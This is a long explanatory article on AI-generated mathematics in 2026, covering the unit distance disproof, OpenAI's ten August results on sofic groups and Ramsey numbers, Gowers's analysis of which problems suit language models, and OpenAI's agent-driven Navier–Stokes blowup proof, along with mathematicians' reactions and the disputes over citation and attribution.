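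Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that the model's paper leaves out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians are expected to cite what influenced them, so when a person doesn't cite such work, colleagues assume that the person didn't know it and had the ideas independently. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that has in some sense absorbed the whole literature. Wood expects people to write many papers containing ideas that an AI suggested, and wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite in such cases. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to derive a headline result from their papers, as the chain of thought suggests it did. Alon and colleagues supply the missing references, but they had to reconstruct them, and the connections that experts recognise afterwards may not be the ones the model used.

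Wood also doubts that the problem was beyond people. She believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier, and they had looked for a counterexample for as long as they spent on the AI's solution, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim is plausible, since the group simplified the proof very quickly, but no one can test it. Her imagined group would also already know that the conjecture is false and that number theorists are the people to ask. A column published by the Mathematical Association of America gives the model credit for this, because it assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. According to the column, a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity".

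### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, first heard about the result in a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof and felt relieved. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He adds that he isn't saying this is what happened.

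To make the comparison more precise, Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could always try every possible set of hints, so the measure also includes the time this takes. A hint of *k* binary digits counts as 2*ᵏ* attempts, plus the time needed to finish the proof. Common advice such as "look for a counterexample" should have a very short code, as if taken from a standard book of hints, but a surprising hint should count for more. If an expert gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it was false counts as more than four binary digits rather than one.

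Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. The second is generic advice that sends the expert back to Erdős's grid, and from there the step to other number fields is natural. The third, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, even allowing for surprise, because much of the rest was in the literature. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of different distances would have needed a much longer list, since it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls this comparison wild speculation.

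Tsimerman's attempt is the closest we have to a test of the measure. He was already looking for a counterexample, using number fields, and had thought of raising the degree, so he had most of the hints, but he still stopped. Sawin doubted that even the third hint would reduce the rest to an exercise. Either the list of hints is longer than it looks to people who have seen the answer, or the obstacle was the time needed to follow them. Tsimerman favours the second explanation, and thinks AI systems may have an edge because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed.

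The contrast between counterexamples and proofs is less convincing. Some counterexamples are single objects that a search can find by chance, but this one is a theorem that suitable sets of points exist, and its proof relies on an infinite tower and a pigeonhole argument. Finding it was much like finding any other proof. Problem 1196 also weakens the contrast. A model proved that conjecture true, and the hint an expert needed, to choose the steps of a random walk with the von Mangoldt weights, can be stated in one sentence.

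Gowers had stronger support for his claim about this particular problem. The model could disprove the conjecture by starting from the best known construction and changing it. If the conjecture had been true, proving it would have required finding the special property of circles that no one has found since 1984. So the length of the hints matters more than whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample, and Gowers bases his own conclusion on length. He thinks AI may have an advantage on problems with short hints because it knows the whole literature and can put effort into unlikely statements.

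He did not expect that limit to last, and in May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than they had looked. He said that no earlier AI proof came close to this one, and he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

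## OpenAI's ten solved problems of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, ten weeks after the unit distance result, OpenAI published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. People used the same model to write the arguments up as manuscripts, and it formalized each argument in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten problems had been open for at least a decade, that the manuscripts run to 249 pages, and that the Lean code leaves no step unproved.

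| Subject | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | What share of *d*-dimensional space can equal balls fill? | At most about 0.658*ᵈ* when *d* is large |
| Codes | How many strings of 0s and 1s can one choose if any two must differ in a given number of places? | Exponentially better bounds |
| Sofic groups | Can finite permutations imitate every group? | No |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Does a certain algebra built from a group always identify the group, if the group is of one very rigid kind? | No |
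| Circuit complexity | How many arithmetic steps does it take to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant without minus signs? | New lower bounds, of order *n*⁴/log *n* for formulas |
| Quantum games | If two players cannot always win a game, how fast does their chance of winning many copies at once fall? | Exponentially, for every two-player game |
| Closest vector problem | How hard is it to find roughly the nearest point of a lattice? | Hard, even if the answer may be off by a factor that grows like a power of the problem's size |
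| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | How large can a convex body be if its centre of mass is the only whole-number point inside it? | The exact maximum in every dimension |
| Ramsey numbers | How large a group avoids a triangle when there are *k* kinds of relationship? | Larger than any exponential in *k* |
| Extremal graph theory | How many lines can a network have if it contains no copy of certain smaller networks? | Results on two old conjectures, which are problems 146 and 180 on Bloom's list |

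OpenAI says the tokens (units of text) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, took this as the price of each solution, but OpenAI gave it as the total for all ten, or about $200 per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a complaint by Tao, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They add that outsiders usually can't tell how much human guidance a model had or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

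The manuscript on quantum games also disappointed Yuen, a specialist. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof explains routine set-up at length, then introduces its main technical idea, a way of aligning the players' quantum states, in the fourth section as if it were obvious. Tao had warned about write-ups that make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

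### Triangles among friends and strangers

Among any six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. To see why, pick one of them, Ann. She knows at least three of the other five, or at least three are strangers to her. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those three know each other, those two and Ann all know one another. If not, the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. Five people are not enough, because they could sit in a ring and each know only their two neighbours. Mathematicians write this as R(3,3) = 6, with one 3 for each kind of relationship.

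With three kinds of relationship, say friends, strangers and rivals, the number is R(3,3,3) = 17. In a group of 17, there are 16 people besides Ann, so at least six of them have the same relationship with her. If two of those six also have that relationship with each other, they form a triangle with Ann. Otherwise the six have only two kinds of relationship among them, so they contain a triangle by the earlier argument. In 1955 Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason showed that a group of 16 need not contain a triangle.

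Let *R_k* be the number for *k* kinds of relationship, which mathematicians usually call colours. The same argument gives an upper limit for every *k*, such as 66 for four kinds and 327 for five. This limit grows roughly like the factorial *k*!. A lower limit requires constructing a large group without a triangle. One way is to replace each person in the ring of five with another ring of five, using two new kinds of relationship inside the small rings. The result has 25 people and four kinds. Two people from one small ring and one from another can't form a triangle, because their relationships mix new kinds with old. Repeating the step gives 5^(*k*/2) people, or about 2.24*ᵏ*. The best lower limit before August grew like 380^(*k*/5), or about 3.28*ᵏ*, according to *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers* (2026).

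Repeating a fixed construction always gives a fixed number to the power *k*, which is exponential growth, and nobody knew whether *R_k* grew any faster. OpenAI's construction proved that it grows faster than any exponential, meaning that for any fixed number, *R_k* eventually exceeds that number to the power *k*. The factorial of *k* also grows this way, and is smaller than 10*ᵏ* up to *k* = 24 and larger from then on.

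The repeated construction is wasteful because it never uses an old kind of relationship inside the small rings. A kind that two groups both avoid internally can safely link them, as long as no three groups form a triangle of that kind. Giving groups different palettes of relationships therefore lets the same kind be used inside some groups and between others. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote after reading the original chains of thought, describes the construction in terms of well-separated palettes and a recursive rule for the links between groups. This reuse makes the base of the exponential itself grow.

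Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, recalls working on an equivalent form of the problem long ago. He asked how few triangle-free networks are needed to include every pair of *n* points between them. Two-part networks can cover every pair using log₂ *n* networks. Using many fewer requires triangle-free networks that need more and more colours to give joined points different colours. He was looking in the right direction, but hadn't necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime.

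Other mathematicians soon extended the construction. *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential* (2026) modifies it to avoid rings of any fixed odd length instead of triangles. *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers* then connects such results to the question of whether a network whose points need many colours must contain a simpler part that also needs many.

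A short argument shows the connection for triangles. Suppose a network needs *n* colours and is coloured with exactly that many. Suppose also that *n* people, one for each colour, have *k* kinds of relationship, with no three people all related in the same way. The network's lines can then be sorted into *k* groups by the relationship between the colours at their two ends. No group contains a triangle, because its corners would correspond to three people all related in the same way. Some group needs at least *n*^(1/*k*) colours, since combining colourings of the *k* groups colours the whole network. Because *R_k* grows faster than exponentially, *k* can grow more slowly than log *n*, and *n*^(1/*k*) becomes as large as one likes. If *R_k* grew only exponentially, *n*^(1/*k*) would stay bounded. In a related case, the paper improves a bound of Bojan Mohar and Hehui Wu from a tower of repeated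 exponentials to a single exponential.

### A group that permutations cannot imitate

A group is a collection of reversible moves that can be done one after another, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. Its multiplication table records which single move each pair of moves amounts to. The whole numbers under addition form an infinite group, which rearrangements of a finite list can approximate. In a row of 1,000 places, for example, "add 1" can shift everything one place to the right and "add 2" can shift everything by two, with whatever falls off the end filling the empty places at the start in any order. Doing "add 1" twice then gives the same result as "add 2" except at two places at most, and a longer row makes the fraction of places that differ as small as one likes.

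A group is sofic if this works for every finite part of its table and every margin of error. The permutations must follow the table at almost every place, and different moves must send almost every place to different destinations. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Benjamin Weiss asked soon afterwards whether every countable group is sofic, and for more than 25 years nobody knew of one that wasn't.

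Whether every group is sofic mattered because Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved several general conjectures for sofic groups (Rényi Institute, 2026). One is Irving Kaplansky's conjecture that if *xy* = 1 in the algebra built from a group, then *yx* = 1 as well. If every group were sofic, these conjectures would hold for all groups. Now that a non-sofic group is known to exist, mathematicians need another proof for such groups, and they can look for counterexamples among them.

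The proof starts from two earlier results on groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity. Roughly, if such a group hardly moves something, it leaves something nearby fixed. Gábor Kun proved that when permutations imitate a group of this kind, the points they permute fall into well-connected pieces, after a negligible number of changes. Kun and Andreas Thom then showed that if there is a single piece, and a second group commutes with the first on it, finite groups can exactly reproduce every finite part of the second group's multiplication table.

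Thompson's group V fails this condition. Finitely many rules determine its whole multiplication table, and it is simple, so any group that obeys those rules without collapsing to a single element contains a copy of V. No finite group can contain one, because V is infinite. Therefore V cannot commute with a property (T) group on a single piece. But Kun's theorem allows many pieces, and if several are identical, V could move places from one to another, a case the Kun–Thom theorem does not cover.

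The model got around this with a group Γ that a move *t* from a larger group squeezes into a smaller copy of itself, leaving room beside the copy for V. The move carries the pieces for Γ to pieces for the copy without changing their size. Each piece for the copy lies almost entirely within one of Γ's pieces, because the copy is part of Γ, so *t* rarely takes a place to a noticeably smaller piece. Since *t* only rearranges a finite set, gains and losses in size must balance, so gains are rare too. (The proof applies this to a bounded measure of size, because the sizes themselves could vary without limit.) The two sets of pieces therefore match almost exactly. V lies inside Γ, so it almost preserves the pieces, and one of them gives the contradiction.

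To get a group with all these properties, the model used matrices over the binary Leavitt algebra, whose basic operations add or remove the first digit of an infinite string of 0s and 1s. V acts on the same strings by exchanging their opening segments. Confining Γ to some of the strings leaves others free for V.

### What the specialists made of it

Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge posted his own construction on the evening of the announcement. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) keeps the model's criterion for a group to be non-sofic but replaces the Leavitt algebra with standard methods he already knew. His group is also torsion-free, which means that no move except doing nothing returns to the start, however many times it is repeated. He calls the model's choice of group clever because groups like V easily contain smaller copies of themselves but almost never have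 property (T). But he concludes from his own construction that the criterion is the key novelty.

He thinks the main new thing about the criterion was its statement. Experts who knew the Kun–Thom paper could probably have proved it, but they might not have thought of it, since there are countless ways to try to strengthen that paper's results and many would be false or useless. AI models have the time to "throw things at the wall and see what sticks". He also points out that OpenAI first said there had been no progress on the problem for at least a decade, although the proof relies on papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI withdrew that claim two days later.

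Kun and Thom used the criterion to build a more flexible family of non-sofic groups within a week. Weisstein records in *Soficity Conjecture* that Sandhu and Thom constructed a hyperbolic non-sofic group in October, meaning one whose large-scale geometry is negatively curved. Thom developed the construction from an AI-generated argument. Ersoy used it in *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) to find non-sofic groups among the Tarski monsters, infinite groups whose smaller subgroups are all generated by a single element. Thom's *A conditional construction of a nonhyperlinear group and the centralizer problem* (2026) constructs a group that even matrices cannot approximate, but only under an unproved assumption.

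Thom also asked whether his own unpublished work had gone into the proof. He and his colleagues had discussed the subject with ChatGPT before the announcement, and he was struck by the proof's skilled, detailed use of methods that were not the most obvious or promising. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that OpenAI's answer to him covered only direct access to his chats. In a statement that also dealt with its Navier–Stokes result, the company had said it could not rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom considers OpenAI's answer misleading. He argues that anonymising a chat removes the name but not the mathematical idea, and that only OpenAI has the data to settle the question. If he is right to be suspicious, the origin of the criterion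 is less clear than Fournier-Facio's explanation suggests.

### Are models only good at counterexamples?

Gowers published his essay on 12 August, eleven days after the announcement. In May he had proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need. Now he asked what kinds of problem suit language models, and began with the popular answer that they suit problems solved by finding an example or counterexample. Nearly all the most famous problems that AI had solved were of this kind, including the non-sofic group, the Ramsey result, the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture, for which Levent Alpöge had published a counterexample found with Claude in July.

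Gowers says models are good at more than counterexamples, since they also prove difficult general statements. He agrees that their strongest theorems had mostly not matched their strongest examples, and tries to explain why.

The logical form of a statement does not determine whether it counts as a theorem or an example. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two ways of measuring length that differ almost as much as possible, and he found them by choosing at random. Both statements say that some constant exists such that, for every *n*, certain objects exist. Yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's result as a theorem and Gluskin's as an example, because different parts were hard. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to *n*, whereas Gluskin could easily find measures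 in dimension *n* but had to make them differ.

Gowers also argues that models cannot have a special talent for showing that things exist, because mathematicians do this in almost all research. For example, someone proving a general theorem may have to find a stronger statement that suits induction, or an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. He thinks he understands quite well why Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, should be true. The difficulty is finding a method strong enough to prove it.

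He also doubts that "counterexample" is the right word for the August results, because people normally use it for an object that refutes something they had good reason to believe. As far as he knew, few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic. Many people believed that *R_k* grew exponentially, but others, including him, were more neutral.

### Knowledge, speed and "nose"

Gowers's remaining explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. They should therefore do well when the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. Certain kinds of example can be found this way, which would explain the pattern without assuming that models have a special talent for examples. He notes that experts are often amazed by a solution at first and later decide that a small hint would have led a person to it,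 as Fournier-Facio did.

He lists eight ways of finding an example. Four suit a model with wide knowledge: trying stock examples, building an object step by step to meet a list of easy conditions, choosing an object at random, and showing that almost every object works. Three need a sense of whether one is making progress: leaving the object unspecified and working out its properties from the attempted proof, trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the proof fails, and starting from a wrong guess and correcting it. He does not put the eighth, combining standard examples in standard ways, in either group.

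Gowers calls this sense "nose". Someone who has it can abandon most lines of thought early and so reach a solution that lies too deep for exhaustive search. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Models might not learn this sense from published proofs, which omit the false starts, and a model that can search quickly has little incentive to develop it. But he thought it might emerge within a year or two, and he expected models to keep improving very quickly.

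OpenAI's account of the non-sofic proof suggests that the model already had some of this sense, but a model wrote the account afterwards, and a tidy reconstruction would make the search look purposeful even if it wasn't. According to the account, the model worked out early on that V had to commute with a property (T) group on a single piece. It tried other constructions, but the errors escaped into the many pieces, so it chose self-similar matrices to prevent this. That is close to choosing the object to fit what the proof needs, and to correcting a wrong guess.

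Gowers suggests that a better test would be to give a designed set of problems to weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, and see which problems they solve. He would be convinced that models had caught up if a model surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. That problem asks how many points can be chosen from a high-dimensional grid of side three with no three in a line. The solution used a method unlike anything he had tried, and many people then used the method elsewhere.

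### The results that came after

OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October made it possible to test the popular answer within two months. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release, of which OpenAI described 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples, so Gowers was right to reject the popular answer. The imbalance he had noticed among the most famous results also soon narrowed, because the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof the Lean community certified in November, is a general statement.

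The October release also reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for roughly one in eleven. This rate is consistent with many attempts and occasional success across problems, but it doesn't show how many attempts the model made on each one. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. That is enough for many false starts, but too little for an exhaustive search by thousands of agents.

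Several solutions support what Gowers says about wide knowledge. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique, replacing a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use it. He had not seen that it could be used on either problem. He calls the solutions deeply creative and says he is stunned.

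Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The Jacobian conjecture fits the first category well because people could check the counterexample quickly. The non-sofic group belongs in both, because it answers a question by example and proving that it is non-sofic took a new criterion resting on two earlier theorems.

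A result from November 2026 is harder to attribute to trying standard ideas. It concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have a method for finding one that uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

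A method of this kind is arguably an example in Gowers's sense, since the difficulty lies in finding it. But specialists had long been close. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached the same speed by using random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came within a factor of about 5 for any realistic network. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, though they could not say how fast that was. If the new method also works only by comparing costs, theirs must take linear time too.

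## The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after its ten August results, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid starting from rest can speed up without limit in a finite time while a smooth outside force acts on it. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof an AI model had produced, by a significant margin, if it held up. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that specialists could learn very little from it. By the end of November, two mathematicians in Shanghai had produced a simplified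 proof.

### The equations and the outside force

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure and *f* any external force, such as gravity. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, so the equation is a form of Newton's second law. The term *ν*Δ*u* represents viscosity, the friction that evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The difficulty comes from (*u*·∇)*u*, which contains the velocity twice, so doubling the speed everywhere makes the term four times as large. A fast flow may therefore concentrate more quickly than friction can spread it out.

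In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a weak sense, meaning they satisfy the equations on average. But nobody could show whether a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or infinite values in the velocity or any of its rates of change, always stays smooth. If the speed became infinite, the equations would no longer describe the fluid, since nothing real moves infinitely fast.

Charles Fefferman's official account of the prize problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. In A and B, the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force. In C and D, it breaks down for some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C, for fluid in unlimited space, and deduced D, for a space that repeats periodically. The official problem therefore allows the outside force in OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

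Most specialists had been thinking about the problem without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago as saying that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had made the forced version a serious line of research, argued that the force was not artificial because every known fluid is under some outside force.

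Nine days after OpenAI's release, Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol posted a theorem that limits what the new method can do. If a flow's core shrinks and becomes symmetric about an axis, as the core of OpenAI's flow does, the flow stays smooth when the outside force is analytic and suitably bounded. An analytic force is one that a power series describes near every point, such as uniform gravity or no force at all, so this kind of proof cannot work without an outside force. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic. It is zero outside a bounded region, and an analytic force with that property would be zero everywhere.

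On 20 November, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had proved blowup with no outside force. They used AI heavily and checked the proof in Lean. They found by computer a flow that almost repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller sizes, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had expected this route to work. The result also settles Silvestre's main problem, by a method that draws little on OpenAI's.

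### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company attempted the problem after its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They were training a new internal model and set agents running on it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Some groups received the statements that assert smoothness, and others received C and D, which assert breakdown.

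Nearly 100 agents also solved a problem OpenAI had listed as "easier". In about 50 hours they proved that a frictionless fluid, which obeys the Euler equations, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

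People therefore chose the problem, split up its variants, decided when to concentrate on it and moved ideas between groups. OpenAI does not describe them as contributing mathematics, but this was a more closely managed effort than the single prompt that solved Problem 1196. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, which NPR priced at $6 million to $10 million, while each of the August results cost roughly $200.

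The Lean code is 616,000 lines long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares the 17 hours with a 2005 rule of thumb that a person needs forty hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, which is a guess, OpenAI's 166-page manuscript would have taken a person 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work.

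The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems for almost a year with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute that followed. Buckmaster says OpenAI was willing to make him an author but not Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic, and he suspects OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI says that no person or agent there saw their work before it was public, though the caveat about anonymised user data that Thom objected to also applies to their work.

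### A vortex that shrinks

Any flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations if one may choose the force afterwards, because the force *f* can be defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into the equations. It is therefore easy to write down a solution that reaches infinite speed, but hard to find one whose force stays smooth right up to the moment of breakdown.

The flow in OpenAI's 166-page manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, centres on a thin spinning column. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards on one side of a dividing layer and downwards on the other. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in their arms, and the outflow along the axis makes room for more fluid to follow. Friction carries some of the spin back out.

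If *τ* is the time left before the breakdown, the column's radius is about √*τ*. Friction can spread motion about that far in the time remaining, so it acts about as fast as the inward flow but does not stop it. The column's height is about *τ*^(1/2 − *h*) and its speed about *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed positive number below 1/100.

The energy stays finite because the column shrinks so quickly. When the remaining time falls a hundredfold, the radius and height each shrink about tenfold, so the volume falls about a thousandfold. The speed rises slightly more than tenfold, which multiplies the energy per unit volume by about a hundred. The column's total energy therefore falls by about nine tenths.

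OpenAI compares the column to spaghetti, but it stretches extremely slowly. For its height to grow tenfold relative to its radius, the remaining time must fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. The small number *h* still matters because it makes the speed grow slightly faster than 1/√*τ*. Earlier theorems rule out a breakdown in an axially symmetric flow whose speed grows only like 1/√*τ*, at least when there is no outside force.

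Inside the column, all the terms of the equations nearly balance. Far from the column, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly at greater distances, and this motion also solves the equations. In the ring between these two regions, the terms do not balance. The outside force needed to sustain the flow there grows without limit as *τ* approaches zero, so the vortex alone does not prove statement C.

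### Ripples that cancel the excess

OpenAI's flow therefore includes fine ripples in the ring, called pulses in the manuscript. They supply the missing push by moving momentum within the fluid.

A ripple can move spin outwards even though its own motion averages to zero. Suppose that fluid moves outwards and spins slightly faster than its surroundings at some places around the ring, and moves inwards and spins slightly slower at others. The outward streams carry extra spin out, and the inward streams bring in less spin than the surrounding fluid has, so both move spin outwards. The two effects add up instead of cancelling, just as 1 and −1 average to zero but their squares average to 1.

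The ripples take their energy from the vortex. If the rate of spin falls steeply enough with distance from the axis, a parcel of fluid with slightly too much spin moves outwards, where its surroundings spin more slowly. This increases its surplus, so it moves outwards faster. Each ripple starts from an exponentially small outside push and grows exponentially. Meanwhile, the vortex drags the inner and outer parts of the ripple around at different speeds, which squeezes its waves closer together until friction damps them. OpenAI arranges finer and finer ripples, one after another, as the breakdown approaches.

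The ripples must supply two kinds of push, one around the axis and one along it. A ripple's effect is proportional to the square of its strength, so it can be made larger or smaller but not reversed. OpenAI uses two families of ripples that carry the two kinds of momentum in different proportions. Together they can supply only mixtures that lie between those proportions, so the vortex must have a shape for which the missing push falls within that range at every point of the ring.

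Changing the shape of the vortex near the axis can also upset the balance much farther out, because the pressure and the inward flow at one radius depend on the flow at other radii. OpenAI's construction tracks five totals, each a sum over all radii up to a given one. If a change is followed by small corrections that restore all five totals, and the pressure on the axis stays fixed, the flow beyond the corrections is unchanged.

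Even then small errors remain, and the proof removes them with further corrections. The remainder is smooth, and it falls to zero at the point of breakdown, along with all its rates of change. The outside force therefore never pushes the fluid to infinite speed. It starts the ripples and makes up for what they do not cancel.

### Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and convex integration

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working by hand on simpler equations, building flows that break down under an outside force. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) explained their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. It starts with a flow that obeys the equations under some smooth force. Near the time of breakdown, one adds a faint, very fine ripple, chosen so that the new flow almost obeys the equations with the same force. The existing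 flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, but the extra force needed stays tiny. One then repeats the step, adding a still finer ripple to the combined flow. After infinitely many rounds the flow has a singularity, but the extra forces shrink so fast that their sum is smooth.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this with a smooth force for the equation for a fluid seeping through a porous material. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that also works for the Euler equations and for a simplified model of a fluid driven by differences in density. Tao thought it would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

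Convex integration also adds finer and finer ripples, but uses them to correct a flow that satisfies the equations only up to an error. The averaged products of the ripples cancel most of the error, leaving a smaller one at a finer scale. Repeating this step forever gives a limit that is usually rough, so it solves the equations only in Leray's weak sense. Buckmaster and Vicol used the method to show that one initial flow can lead to several weak solutions of finite energy.

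In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) found the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa close in spirit to convex integration, except that the fine ripples barely act back on the larger flow. In OpenAI's proof, the larger flow amplifies the ripples, as in the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the ripples act back on it to cancel an error, as in convex integration. But in the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the singularity comes from the accumulation of ripples. In OpenAI's proof, it is in the vortex, which shrinks according to a fixed rule, and the ripples only keep the required force under control.

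On the day of the announcement, this difference was easy to miss. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Both proofs did use a carefully designed smooth force to produce a breakdown. OpenAI's summary of previous work gives convex integration as a precedent for the ripples and cites earlier studies of vortex instability, but it mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. Melanie Matchett Wood had complained of similar gaps in the unit distance paper, and here too a reader cannot tell which earlier work the model drew on.

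### Eighty days

In late September, few people could say what the proof had taught them. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the 25 Fields medallists who signed a declaration about AI and mathematics on 11 September, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". It did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea connected to other work. He expected it to help the field after serious rewriting.

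Poor writing was not unique to OpenAI. Alpöge and Buckmaster had described an early AI-written version of their Euler proof as the worst write-up in the history of mathematics, and they released their papers before they had finished rewriting them. But Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour. Nobody could have done that for OpenAI's proof in the first week, because no human author had worked through it.

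NPR's headline was nevertheless too strong. The manuscript opens with about four pages describing the vortex, the excess force and the ripples in physical terms, with little mathematics. By the time the story appeared, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol had posted their theorem on what flows of this kind can and cannot do. A few specialists had learned something definite within nine days, though more from the outline of the flow than from the details of the proof.

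Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai set out to make the details readable. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), first posted in September, covers the construction of the vortex in about 180 pages, compared with roughly 80 in OpenAI's manuscript. It includes a simpler model that explains how the innermost part of the column works, but Lei and Ren claimed no original mathematical contribution. In late October the analyst Scott Armstrong reported that groups of specialists had largely grasped the idea of the proof. On 4 November Lei and Ren added *Part II* (2026), on how the ripples cancel the excess force.

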